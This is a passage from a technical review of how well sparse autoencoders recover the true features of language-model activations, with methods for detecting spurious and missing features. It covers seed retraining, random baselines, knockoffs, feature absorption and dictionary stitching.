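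Tang and colleagues also prove that bad resting points are common. In their simplest example, one atom lies midway between two perpendicular features and fires for both, while a second atom never fires. Neither changing the decoder alone nor slightly changing the encoder alone lowers the loss. They show that such a point exists for every assignment of features to atoms that gives at least one atom several features, provided some encoder can produce that assignment. This doesn't prove that gradient descent gets stuck there, because training changes the encoder and decoder together.

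The same argument offers an explanation for *absorption*, in which a general atom stops firing on a special case that another atom now represents. For example, one atom might fire only for border collies, while the "dog" atom fires for every other breed. Tang and colleagues show that if an encoder can produce a clean division into parent concepts, it can also produce one with absorption. However, their theory assumes that features are independent, and a breed and its parent concept are strongly dependent.

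### Recovery with several active features

*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) allows several features to be active at once, as long as the number active stays bounded as n grows. Its uniqueness theorem applies even when n is unknown, and it allows another dictionary to split one feature into several atoms. The theorem requires nearly perpendicular atoms and limits how often features occur together. Among the activations that contain one feature, the share that also contain any particular other feature must be well below 1/√n.

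For n = 4,096 features, the 1/√n limit on overlap is 1.6%. If 40 features fire at random, then whenever one fires, any other given feature already has about a 1% chance of firing too. Features for French and for French legal vocabulary would far exceed the limit. In simulations with 256 features in 48 dimensions and three features active at a time, recovery fell sharply as the overlap between the pair that fired together most often approached 1/√n.

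Their training method, *bias adaptation*, adjusts each encoder offset until the atom fires at a chosen frequency. They prove in a second theorem that a simplified version finds every feature within a fixed number of steps. The target frequency must be higher than the feature's own frequency f and, in the range that applies to most language models, lower than roughly √f. For a feature that appears on one token in 10,000, the target must be between 0.01% and about 1%. The full method divides the atoms into groups with different targets to find both common and rare features.

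The proof assumes random atoms and fixed offsets, and it scales down the SAE's output so far that the atoms don't influence one another during training. It then has to rely on some atom starting close enough to each feature by luck, which takes about

n·(1/p)^(1/h²)

atoms. Here p is the target frequency and h is roughly the feature's strength when the whole code has length 1. With three equally strong features and p = 1%, this is a million atoms per feature. With 40, it would be 10⁸⁰. The simulations needed at most three atoms per feature, because atoms that do interact avoid learning the same feature twice. The theorem therefore leaves out much of what makes training work.

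On a real language model, Chen and colleagues could check only whether the same features appear after retraining. Their method was more reproducible than TopK, but an SAE with the ordinary ℓ1 penalty was more reproducible than their method in three of four comparisons.

### When the objective rewards the wrong atoms

More data or a better optimiser will not always help. *Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes in Sparse Reconstruction* studies the sparse-reconstruction objective with unlimited data. Even then, a dictionary that merges two features into one atom, or splits one feature across several, can score better than the correct one. Absorption arises in sequence, because each selected atom changes the residual that later atoms fit. The error that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found when L0 is too low is a special case of the wrong dictionary scoring better.

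The same work separates recovering a feature's direction from recovering its activation pattern, and shows that neither implies the other in general. An atom could point exactly along the French direction but have such a low threshold that it also fires on Spanish. Another could point partly towards formal style and still fire on exactly the French inputs. The first would be better for steering the model and the second for detecting French, so anyone claiming recovery should specify which they measured.

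The theorem by Zhou and Klindt is a more hopeful starting point because it derives the sparse structure from the task the network was trained on. But it covers only the layer that feeds the final linear readout, and someone still has to learn the dictionary.

Zhou and Klindt tested that last step on networks trained in this way. A supervised version of the LASSO recovered the causes almost perfectly at every sparsity level they tried. Unsupervised dictionary learning reached a correlation of about 0.86 when one cause was active at a time, and noticeably less as more causes were active at once. The activations contained enough information to recover the causes, so the lower correlation came from having to learn the dictionary without labels.

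### Calibrating a method on a planted dictionary

No theorem here covers a realistic SAE, so the practical alternative is to measure how well the training method works on data with a known answer. The researcher *plants* a dictionary, generates activations from it, trains an SAE on them and counts how many planted atoms come back. The result is informative only if the planted data resemble the real case:

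1. Take d from the language model, and n and k from the SAE under test. Repeat with larger values of n and k, since the network may have more features than the SAE reports.
2. Match how often features fire, how strong they are and which ones fire together. The simplest way is to reuse the SAE's own codes and dictionary, as in the simulated activations for comparing encoders.
3. Add noise about as large as the SAE's reconstruction error.
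4. Train a new SAE from scratch with the same settings and the same number of activations.
5. Pair each planted atom with a different learned one. Report the share recovered in each band of firing frequency, along with the share of learned atoms that match nothing.

Reusing the SAE's codes probably makes the test too easy, because those codes contain only features and combinations that an SAE has already represented. A poor score is therefore more worrying than it would be on a harder test.

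The bands in step 5 matter because an average can hide the loss of nearly all rare features. Chen and colleagues planted 384 features in 100 dimensions and made half of them rarer than the rest. With a single target frequency, recovery of the rarer half dropped significantly once those features fired less than 0.3 times as often as the common ones. With grouped targets, the SAE still found a fair portion of the rarer features even when they fired less than a tenth as often as the common ones.

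The *Linear Representation Bench*, by Tang and colleagues, provides a planted dictionary of 1,000 features in 768 dimensions. Each feature is active independently on 1% of inputs, so about 10 are active at a time. The SAEs have 16,000 atoms. A planted feature's best match is its largest absolute cosine with any learned encoder direction, and the feature counts as recovered if this exceeds a threshold, typically 0.9 or 0.95. A Matryoshka SAE trains nested dictionaries of increasing size together, and each must reconstruct the input by itself.

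| SAE | Features recovered | Mean best match | Atoms active per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 84.9% | 0.983 | 54 |
| BatchTopK | 84.8% | 0.981 | 65 |
| Matryoshka | 83.7% | 0.982 | 59 |
| JumpReLU | 0% | 0.237 | 1,572 |
| ReLU | 0% | 0.205 | 2,787 |

The TopK SAE came close to most of the features it failed to recover, since its mean score of 0.983 is possible only if those features had an average best match of at least 0.88. The ReLU SAE did barely better than 16,000 random directions, which would score about 0.15. But it had 2,787 active atoms for 10 active features, so its failure may reflect a poorly chosen penalty more than its design.

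The recovery score also ignores spurious atoms. The TopK SAE could find 849 features and get the same score whatever its other 15,000 atoms represented. The score can also miss features that the decoder has learned, because it uses encoder directions, and an encoder can read out a feature accurately without pointing in the same direction as the decoder.

A recovery rate means little without the threshold for counting a feature as recovered. In a separate experiment on ReLU SAEs, Tang and colleagues fixed 100 atoms near known features during training and reported 85.5% recovery with a mean best match of 0.292. Both numbers can be right only if the threshold was about 0.34 or lower.

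They also varied the largest inner product allowed between planted atoms from 0.05 to 0.5, and TopK recovery stayed between 84% and 85%. The experiment never tested a highly coherent dictionary, so it can't show whether high coherence hurts recovery. Among 1,000 random atoms in 768 dimensions, inner products rarely exceed about 0.17, so the procedure for generating atoms would have accepted random ones at limits of 0.2 and 0.5.

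The benchmark is much easier than a language model. It has 1.3 features per dimension, whereas the larger Gemma-2-2B dictionaries in the dimension check had 32 atoms per dimension. Its features fire independently and equally often, and each appears about 1,000 times in the 100,000 training examples. In a harder test, described in the next section, SAEs found only 7 to 9% of the planted features. SynthSAEBench, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used to show the trade-off between spurious and missing features, is another option for larger-scale tests.

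Even a well-matched planted dictionary satisfies the main assumption by construction, because its activations are sparse sums of fixed directions plus noise. If a method recovers few of the planted features that fire on one token in 100,000, there is little reason to trust it on equally rare features in the language model. Even if it recovers nearly all of them, the result applies to the language model only to the extent that the model's own activations have this form.

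## Testing for spurious features without ground truth

With a planted dictionary, a researcher can count the learned atoms that match no planted atom. A real network has no list of true features to compare with, so tests for spurious features rely on indirect signs. Three kinds of test need only activations, and a fourth also needs labelled text.

| Test | Evidence against a feature | What can still pass |
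|---|---|---|
| Retrain from other random starts | No similar atom returns | Errors that the training objective favours every time |
| Compare with partly random SAEs | They score as well, so the score is no evidence for the feature | Atoms that mix several true features |
| Compare with an untrained network | The same kind of feature appears there | Learned features that the SAE has merged or split |
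| Compare with synthetic copies (knockoffs) | The copy predicts a label as well | Any atom that carries information about the label |

### Retraining from another random start

A method that recovers the true dictionary must find the same atoms in a second run. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, checked this in four steps:

1. Train two SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random start.
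2. Pair each atom with exactly one atom of the other SAE, so that the average cosine similarity is as high as possible. The Hungarian algorithm finds this pairing efficiently.
3. Do the same for the encoder directions.
4. Count a feature as shared if both pairings give it the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each.

Two SAEs with 32,768 atoms trained on Pythia-160M shared 42% of their atoms, and two with 131,000 atoms trained on Llama 3 8B, a larger open model from Meta, shared 30%. Adding more SAEs to the comparison increased the share of atoms with a match only slowly. With nine SAEs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the atoms in any one of them had no counterpart in the other eight.

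Many of these unmatched atoms have convincing labels. One fired on abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its description predicted its activity with a score of 0.865 out of 1. Its assigned partner in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of 0.10 to it and fired on fragments of words, often in non-English text.

The SAEs being compared must start from different random seeds. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in Gemma Scope, its public collection, began from the same seed. Two SAEs from that collection may therefore resemble each other partly because they started alike.

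Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that researchers should routinely report agreement between runs. Their score is the average absolute cosine between paired atoms. To test whether a high score between runs indicates that an SAE has found the true features, they planted 16 features in 8 dimensions, with three active at a time. The TopK SAE's atoms matched the planted features with a score of 0.97, and the score between runs rose along with it during training to a similar final value. An ordinary ReLU SAE matched the planted features with a score of 0.63, close to the roughly 0.6 expected from two unrelated random dictionaries of this size.

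The two scores come apart when the SAE has the wrong number of atoms:

| Planted features | Atoms in the TopK SAE | Match with the planted features | Match between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 160 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 800 | 80 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

With 80 atoms to spare, the SAE found nearly all the true features, but different runs filled the surplus differently.

On Pythia-160M, Song and colleagues reached a score of 0.80 with 16,384 atoms, where random dictionaries would score about 0.14. This is consistent with the 42% that Paulo and Belrose found on the same model, because an average of 0.80 can include many poor matches, and about a sixth of the pairs had a cosine below 0.58. Song and colleagues also used half as many atoms, read activations from a different place in the network, and chose each design's settings to maximise agreement. The rarest features had an average cosine of 0.51 between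 runs and the most frequent 0.96, so a single score for the whole dictionary is a poor guide to how well a rare feature matches between runs.

For a single feature, it is better to estimate how often it reappears across training runs. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and looked for each atom of one SAE in the other 95. About 52% of atoms reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. Longer training reduced the share of these unstable atoms, which levelled off at around 8% after 10 billion tokens.

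Few users can do 96 runs, but even five extra runs help. A feature that returns in half of runs has only a 3% chance of appearing in all five, compared with 77% for a feature that returns in 95% of runs.

### What agreement and disagreement prove

If an atom doesn't reappear in another run, at least one run has failed to recover the dictionary, which refutes any claim that this training method reliably does so. This doesn't prove that the atom is spurious. It may be a true feature that the other run missed, which can happen with rare features because an SAE with too few atoms learns them only sometimes. The atom may also be one of several ways to describe a small subspace that every run finds, as Gerasimov and colleagues saw with their planted features.

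Agreement between runs is weaker evidence because a biased objective can produce the same wrong atom every time. When L0 is too low, for example, the objective favors mixing features that occur together, and different runs can learn the same mixtures. Runs can also agree because they share training text. Neither Paulo and Belrose nor Gerasimov and colleagues varied the data or its order, so their tests could not expose an atom that exists only because of a quirk in that text.

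This makes it risky to choose settings by agreement. As Gerasimov and colleagues raised k from 32 to 80, the share of stable atoms fell steadily from 62% to 50%. A researcher who maximised stability over this range would pick the smallest k, even though too small a k corrupts atoms. Song and colleagues recommend choosing k by agreement because, they argue, agreement also drops when k is too small, but the GPT-2 results show no such drop for k as low as 32.

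The studies also disagree about which design is most stable. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap between ReLU SAEs trained with an ℓ1 penalty than between TopK SAEs. Gerasimov and colleagues found the same, with only 0.3% of the ReLU atoms unstable, but the ReLU SAEs had worse reconstruction. Song and colleagues ranked TopK above ReLU, perhaps partly because many atoms in their ReLU SAEs almost never fired. These atoms matched poorly and pulled the average down.

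A cosine of 0.7 is also a lenient standard for calling two features the same. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) proposed a stricter test for image models. The test removes one feature's contribution from a layer, runs the rest of the network, and records how the output changes. It then does the same with the feature's partner from another training run. The pair passes if the difference between the two changes is at most half the size of the first change.

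Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and SAE size. None passed when the second SAE had random atoms or when Li shuffled the partners among trained features. If every run learns the same wrong atom, that atom would still pass.

Li also gives a formula for how much the two contributions differ at the layer itself, before the rest of the network runs. As a share of the first contribution's energy, the difference is

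1 + r² − 2rcρ,

where c is the cosine between the atoms, ρ is the cosine between their strengths across all tokens, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. Li's limit for this difference is 0.25. Two atoms with a cosine of 0.7 and identical strengths differ by 0.6, far above the limit. No choice of r brings the difference down to 0.25 unless cρ is at least 0.87. Predicting the outcome from this formula was wrong for at most 1.3% of pairs on the main test images, so a user can usually skip the rest of the network.

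The formula includes ρ because matching atoms do not guarantee matching codes, as the retraining experiments by Nelson and colleagues showed.

### Comparing with partly random autoencoders

Researchers usually defend a set of features by its scores for reconstruction, interpretability and usefulness in simple tasks. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether these scores distinguish learned features from random ones. They first used data with planted features to test whether good reconstruction implies recovery of those features.

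The experiment used 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions as the true features, with about 20 active at a time. Each SAE had 3,200 atoms and a target of 20 active features, matching the data. In one version, every feature was equally common. In the other, frequencies ranged from about one input in 300,000 to one in 16, which is closer to what researchers see in language models.

| Design | Recovered, equal frequencies | Recovered, unequal frequencies |
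|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 3 of 3,200 features | 7–9% |
| JumpReLU | almost none | 7–9% |
| Matryoshka | almost none | 7–9% |

With unequal frequencies, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance but found almost only the most common features. The most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all feature activations, so an SAE can explain most of the variance while missing nine features in ten. If recovery strictly followed frequency, the rarest features among the 43% that TopK recovered would fire about once in 1,100 inputs, and the rarest that the other designs recovered would fire about once in 30 or 40.

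BatchTopK did far better on the easier benchmark by Tang and colleagues. But the test it did poorly on has as many features per dimension as the Gemma-2-2B dictionaries have atoms per dimension, so the poor result is more relevant to SAEs of that size.

Korznikov and colleagues based TopK's 99.9% score only on the directions it learned. The score comes from the synthetic test that failed the dimension check, so efficient methods cannot reliably recover the codes, even with the true dictionary. Learning the directions is still possible because training can combine evidence from every input on which a feature is active, while each code must be inferred from a single input. TopK's codes must often be wrong, if only because the true number of active features varies around 20 and equals 20 on just 9% of inputs. A good match between atoms and true features is therefore no evidence that an explanation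 of one activation lists the right features.

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues built three baselines. Each is an ordinary SAE with one part held at or near random values during training:

- **Frozen decoder:** the atoms stay at their random starting directions, and only the rest of the SAE learns.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each atom may move, but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.
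- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder directions stay random, so training can adjust only the thresholds and the decoder.

They trained these baselines alongside normal SAEs on 500 million tokens. The main results for Gemma-2-2B compare a baseline with a fully trained SAE on three measures. For interpretability, one language model describes a feature and another uses the description to predict which texts activate it. The baseline scored 0.87 and the SAE 0.90. On probing, which identifies a concept such as sentiment from a single feature, the baseline scored 0.69 and the SAE 0.72. On causal editing, the baseline scored 0.73 and the SAE 0.72. An edit succeeds if, for example, the model now places Paris in Japan but still says that Parisians speak French.

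No single baseline achieved all three results. The next table gives the scores of BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active features.

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The probing result comes from the frozen decoder and the editing result from the soft-frozen one. Chance is 0.5 for probing, so the soft-frozen SAE's margin over chance was more than a quarter smaller than the trained SAE's. Across two models and three layers, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better at reconstruction in all 30 comparisons, at probing in 21 and at editing in 20. The paper's word "match" is too strong for most of these comparisons, although the gaps are uncomfortably small.

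Interpretability and probing scores depend only on when a feature fires, which the encoder determines. An SAE with a frozen decoder can still train its encoder, so its good probing scores are not very surprising, even though its atoms are random. The frozen encoder is the fairer baseline for these two scores, and it did worse. Only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7 for interpretability, whereas the trained SAE averaged 0.90.

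Atoms in the soft-frozen decoder can still learn, because each only has to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. An atom that starts perpendicular to a useful direction can turn until its cosine with that direction is 0.6, since 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature has practically no chance of lying within reach of any atom. This is right for an exact match, but every atom can still turn partway toward the feature. They also tried a limit of 0.95, which allows a cosine of only about 0.31 with a perpendicular target. The editing score fell to 0.681 and the probing score to 0.637. Most of the editing score therefore remains when the atoms have learned very little, which supports their main conclusion.

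Some scores are uninformative at some layers. At a later layer of Gemma-2-2B, the trained BatchTopK SAE scored 0.512 for editing, barely above its baselines, which scored between 0.491 and 0.509. Reporting only the trained SAE's score there would have shown nothing about its features.

Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three baselines alongside any new SAE, on the same data, and examining the gap between the SAE and the baselines separately for each score. If the gap is small, that score gives no reason to believe the trained features are real, though it does not show that they are spurious. A large gap is evidence that the SAE has learned something, but even an atom that mixes French with legal vocabulary could easily outscore a random one.

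On real activations, TopK's frozen versions also scored close to the trained one. Korznikov and colleagues take this as a sign that TopK's success with planted features was an artefact of the simple setting, but if the scores cannot detect good features, close scores cannot show that TopK's features are bad. TopK also outperformed BatchTopK on SynthSAEBench, where features are correlated, with an average best match of 0.83 against 0.49 when both could use 100 features.

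### Comparing with an untrained network

A baseline can also randomise the network instead of the SAE. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers with the same mean and variance, then trained ordinary SAEs on the activations. The interpretability scores and several measures of reconstruction came close to those for the trained network, especially in the larger models. The interpretability scores dropped to near chance only in a control that gave each word a new random input vector every time it appeared.

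A random network has learned nothing, so these scores cannot show that a feature reflects learned computation. But the features need not be spurious in the sense of recovery theory. If the input vectors are already sparse sums, Dz, a random linear layer W turns them into (WD)z, which keeps the sparse code z and changes the dictionary from D to WD. An SAE could then correctly recover properties of the text from a network that does nothing useful with them. Heap and colleagues suggest this explanation and another, that random layers make their inputs look sparser than they were. Toy experiments gave some support to both. They explicitly do not claim that SAEs learn nothing more from trained networks.

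Heap and colleagues did find one measure that separated trained models from random ones, the spread of each feature's activity over different tokens. In trained models this spread grew from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract properties. In random models most features stayed tied to one or a few tokens.

A user can therefore train the same SAE on a randomised copy of the model and compare the features. If the randomised copy also produces thousands of features that fire on a single word, such a feature in the original model is unremarkable. A feature that responds to an idea in many different wordings is harder to dismiss this way, although the SAE may still have merged it with another feature.

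Retraining SAEs also distinguishes trained networks from random ones. When Gerasimov and colleagues ran their stability test on a randomly initialised GPT-2, the share of stable features fell sharply, yet the automatic explanations could still score highly. This is some evidence against the idea that SAEs on random networks recover the sparse structure of the text, since SAEs that recovered this structure should find the same features in every run.

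### Controlling false discoveries with knockoffs

Researchers often look for features by checking which ones are related to a label, such as whether a film review is positive. With 32,768 features and the usual 5% significance level, about 1,600 would appear related by chance even if none were. *Model-X knockoffs* are a statistical method for limiting the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false findings among those reported. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied the method to an SAE:

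1. Record the strengths of all candidate features on a set of labelled texts.
2. Generate a synthetic copy of each feature, its knockoff, without looking at the labels. The knockoffs must imitate the originals so well that swapping any feature with its knockoff leaves the joint distribution of all the columns unchanged.
3. Train one classifier to predict the label from the originals and knockoffs together.
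4. For each feature, subtract the absolute weight of its knockoff from its own absolute weight. Call the result W.
5. Find the smallest threshold t at which (1 + the number of features with W ≤ −t), divided by the number with W ≥ t, is at most the target rate q. Report the features with W ≥ t.

The method works because a feature that adds no information about the label is interchangeable with its knockoff, so its W is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of features below −t therefore estimates how many useless features are above t by chance.

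Enkhbayar applied the method to the 512 features with the highest average activity from an SAE on Pythia-70M, using 4,096 film-review sentences and a q of 0.1. The method selected 129 features at a threshold of 0.158. The formula implies that at most 11 features had a W of −0.158 or less.

Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of the features carry information about sentiment and that 75% do not. The claim about the 75% does not follow, because a feature that carries information can still miss the threshold when there is too little data. The method also does not guarantee that at most 10% of the 129 selected features are false. The 10% limit applies to the average over repetitions of the whole procedure, and Enkhbayar ran it with one random seed.

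A more serious problem is that the knockoffs came from a Gaussian distribution. SAE strengths are never negative and are usually exactly zero, while a Gaussian copy is almost never zero. One of the top ten features was active on only 5% of inputs, so it was easy to tell from its knockoff. Such a feature violates the swapping condition in step 2, which the guarantee depends on. The 10% can't be trusted without knockoffs built for sparse data.

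Even perfect knockoffs would test only whether a feature adds information about the chosen label beyond what the other features provide. A genuine feature for French text would probably fail a sentiment test, while an atom that merges praise with exclamation marks could pass. If the SAE has split one sentiment feature into two nearly identical atoms, both may fail because each adds little once the classifier has the other. Knockoffs could also select atoms from an SAE with a frozen random decoder, since single features from such SAEs identify concepts well above chance.

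A feature that is relevant to a label may respond to something else that occurs with the label. Ma and colleagues took the 100 features that best separated reasoning from ordinary text in each of 22 set-ups, and inserted a few of the tokens most strongly associated with each feature into ordinary text. This raised the activity of 45% to 90% of the features. For 248 of the remaining features, they used a language model to search for ordinary text that activated the feature and paraphrased reasoning that did not. None of the 248 met their criteria for a genuine reasoning feature.

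These tests are easy to run and worth copying, but they are strict. A feature counted as sensitive to tokens if any one of several ways of inserting them had even a small effect, and the language model had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples. Such a long search might find exceptions to most useful features, so the result would be more informative if a feature known to be genuine passed the same tests.

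### Whether a useful feature needs to be true

Some researchers do not expect SAEs to recover true features. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features are best seen as a "pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space". On this view, a feature only has to be useful. An atom that reliably flags fraudulent requests is useful whether it represents fraud or a mixture of urgency and bank details.

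Song and colleagues accept that features from a single run can be valuable for exploration, but argue that a decomposition is much more useful for science when its parts are stable across runs. Otherwise every new SAE needs new labels, and nobody can replicate a finding about a particular feature. They especially want stability to be measured for claims about causes or safety. Li's removal test could be a middle position, since it requires only that an edit has the same effect in another run, not that the feature is true.

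The argument from usefulness is sound for tasks with a measurable outcome, provided the user measures that outcome on new data and compares it with the result of a simpler method. SAEs can do worse than the simpler method, as they did against raw activations in the Gemma-2-2B tests by Barin-Pacela and colleagues. Good results also apply only to inputs like those tested. For example, an atom that mixes urgency with bank details will miss a fraudster who shows no urgency.

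An explanation of a single activation usually claims more than that its features are useful. An explanation such as "French, legal vocabulary, negation" is supposed to list what the network represents at that point, but the individual items have not been checked against a measured outcome. Usefulness is even weaker evidence that something is absent. An SAE can flag fraud almost perfectly and have no atom for deception, in which case the absence of deception from its explanations is not evidence that the network doesn't represent it.

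## Testing for missing features without ground truth

Missing features are harder to test for than spurious ones because the researcher has no atom to examine. A missing feature may not even raise the reconstruction error, since other atoms can supply its share of the activation. An SAE can miss a feature in four ways.

A feature may be missing because the dictionary has no atom for it. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, trained SAEs of eight sizes on GPT-2 Small. The SAE with 1,536 atoms has one for the phrase "make sure". In the SAE with 768 atoms, the closest atoms have a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with that atom.

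An SAE may also merge a feature with others. Leask and colleagues give the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. An SAE with six atoms can have one for each colour and each shape, so a blue square activates two. An SAE with nine can instead have one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. This lowers the sparsity penalty but leaves the larger SAE with no atom for "blue" alone.

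Some features are too rare for an SAE of a given size to learn. Researchers at Anthropic found dictionary atoms for certain chemical elements in a larger SAE but not in a smaller one.

Finally, absorption can stop the right atom from firing on some inputs where the feature is present. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found an atom for Gemma-2-2B that fires on words starting with S but not on "short".

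### How absorption creates gaps

On "short", a different atom fires, one specific to that word. Its cosine similarity to the direction that a simple classifier uses for "starts with S" is only 0.12, about a fifth of the main atom's. But the "short" atom fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes about as much of that direction as the main atom does.

The network relies on the "starts with S" component of the "short" atom. When Chanin and colleagues removed the whole atom from the activation, the network's preference for S as the first letter dropped sharply. When they first took the "starts with S" component out of the atom, removing the rest had no significant effect. An explanation that lists only "short" therefore omits a property that the network represented and used.

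The sparsity penalty causes the SAE to switch off a general atom whenever a more specific one fires. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are perpendicular features, both with strength 1. On the word "short", two separate atoms have a total strength of 2, while a single atom midway between them reconstructs the same activation with a strength of 1.41 and so has a lower sparsity penalty.

Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect with four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions. When the features fired independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. When one feature fired only alongside a more common one, the SAE absorbed the common feature into the atom for the rarer one but still recovered the other two. The true dictionary has a coherence of zero, so low coherence doesn't prevent absorption.

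"A is for Absorption" reports absorption in every language-model SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones. Wider and sparser SAEs had more of it, so enlarging the dictionary to add missing atoms also makes atoms fail to fire more often when their feature is present.

Measuring absorption takes labelled data. Chanin and colleagues looked for words whose first letter the classifier identified correctly but on which none of the SAE's atoms for that letter fired. They counted a word as a case of absorption if one other atom pointed slightly in the classifier's direction and had by far the largest effect on the model's answer. This probably undercounts absorption, because it misses cases where the letter's atoms fire too weakly rather than not at all, and cases where several atoms absorb the feature together.

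*Splitting* is less harmful. One SAE had separate atoms for words starting with lowercase and uppercase L. Together they cover the whole feature, and a researcher can find both.

### Structure in the reconstruction error

If an SAE has no atom for a feature, some of that feature may remain in the residual. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) looks for this by fitting a linear map to predict an SAE's error from the activation. The SAEs were public ones for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, and each map was fitted on 150,000 activations and tested on another 97,000. The maps explained 15% to 72% of the error's variance, depending on the SAE, and typically about half.

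An SAE with missing atoms would produce errors that a linear map can predict from the activation. If all features were perpendicular and the SAE exactly recovered the ones it had atoms for, the error would contain only the missing features. It would be the projection of the activation onto the missing features' directions, so a linear map could predict it perfectly.

In larger dictionaries with the same L0, the predictable part of the error was smaller. The unpredictable part stayed roughly constant in the middle layers and fell slightly in others. Engels and colleagues explain this by dividing the error into three parts:

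- features that the SAE has not learned;
- a dense component of the activation that no sparse dictionary can represent;
- errors that the SAE introduces through wrong atoms or strengths.

"Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders" suggests that the part of an SAE's error that can be linearly predicted from the activations contains mostly missing features and a dense component, while the unpredictable part contains mostly errors introduced by the SAE itself. To test this, the paper treats an SAE's reconstructions as if they were the activations, hides some of the atoms, and adds known amounts of noise to imitate the dense component and the introduced errors. Its estimates of these two components had correlations of 0.98 and 0.90 with the corresponding noise.

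The method failed, however, on activations built from 100,000 random directions in 4,000 dimensions, with about 100 active at a time. Even without noise, the map could not fully predict the contribution of the hidden features, because a single linear map cannot cleanly separate directions that overlap this much. The method would therefore have wrongly attributed some errors to the SAE. The paper argues that random directions are a poor imitation of real activations. This is plausible, but it means that the interpretation of the two parts depends on how the network arranges its features.

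Other evidence for dividing the error this way is modest. Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on each part of the error from one Gemma SAE. The SAE trained on the predictable part left 54% of the variance unexplained, compared with 59% for the other, and its features were slightly more interpretable. Replacing the original encoder with a pursuit algorithm reduced the total error a little but left the unpredictable part almost unchanged, so a weak one-pass encoder probably isn't the main source of that part.

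A predictable error means the SAE leaves out something that a linear map can read from the activation. That could be missing features or dense noise. If no atom covers some dimension, the error there equals the activation, whether that dimension carries a feature or only noise. An SAE that makes all strengths too small, an effect called shrinkage, also leaves a predictable error. Engels and colleagues checked for this and found a cosine similarity of about 0.5 between the predicted error and the activation, whereas pure shrinkage would give nearly 1.

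An error without visible structure is even less informative, because a feature that is merged, absorbed, or midway between two atoms can leave no error at all. A rare feature does leave an error on the few inputs where it occurs, but those inputs barely affect a fit over all inputs.

The error on the particular token is still worth checking, because a large error is a warning sign. A bigger dictionary may not remove that error, since Engels and colleagues found that larger SAEs mostly struggle with the same tokens as smaller ones.

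### Comparing with a larger dictionary

Another way to find missing features is to train a larger SAE and see what it adds. Many of its atoms will be refinements of old ones, so Leask and colleagues developed *stitching* to separate these from new features:

1. For each atom in the larger SAE, find the most similar atom in the smaller one. Call the atom new if their cosine similarity is below a threshold, and a refinement otherwise.
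2. Add the new atoms to the smaller SAE, with the strengths that the larger SAE gives them, and measure the reconstruction error.
3. Link the refinements to the old atoms they resemble, and swap each linked group of old atoms for its counterparts.

For GPT-2, the similarity threshold was set at 0.7 because atoms below it tended to lower the error when added individually to the smaller SAE. Atoms above the threshold tended to raise the error, since the combined SAE then included the same information twice. By this standard, 657 of the 1,536 atoms in the second-smallest SAE were new compared with the smallest.

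The "make sure" atom shows how such a gap can increase error. On inputs where it fires, the smaller SAE's squared error is 0.589 higher than on other inputs, while the larger SAE's is only 0.293 higher. Leask and colleagues found a similar pattern across the 657 new atoms.

They then increased the SAE size in steps from 768 atoms to 12,288. At each step, adding the new atoms lowered the error, and swapping in the refinements also lowered it on average. The smaller SAEs had therefore left out some information and described other information too coarsely.

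Any new atom that correlates with the residual can lower the error, even if it isn't a true feature. Some atoms may also count as new only because the two SAEs started from different random values. Paulo and Belrose found that even SAEs of the same size shared fewer than half their atoms at a similar threshold. Stitching two SAEs of the same size would show how many new atoms to expect from different starting values alone.

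Larger dictionaries can also lose features by merging them. To look for merged features, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the 49,152 atoms of a large one, treating each atom as an activation to explain. This *meta-SAE* had 2,304 atoms and used about four of them to reconstruct each original atom. It split the atom for "Einstein" into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Given descriptions of these parts, a language model picked the correct original atom out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also resembled atoms from smaller SAEs trained directly on the network.

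The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the atoms, so its descriptions are far from complete. They also don't show whether the network represents Einstein as one feature or several.

Leask and colleagues conclude that no dictionary size is *canonical*, in the sense of giving a unique and complete list of features that cannot be divided further. Reconstruction error fell by 58% between the smallest and largest SAEs and was still falling at 98,304 atoms. If a concept is absent from one dictionary, it's worth looking in both larger and smaller ones before concluding that the network doesn't represent it.

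### Conditions that an optimal dictionary must satisfy

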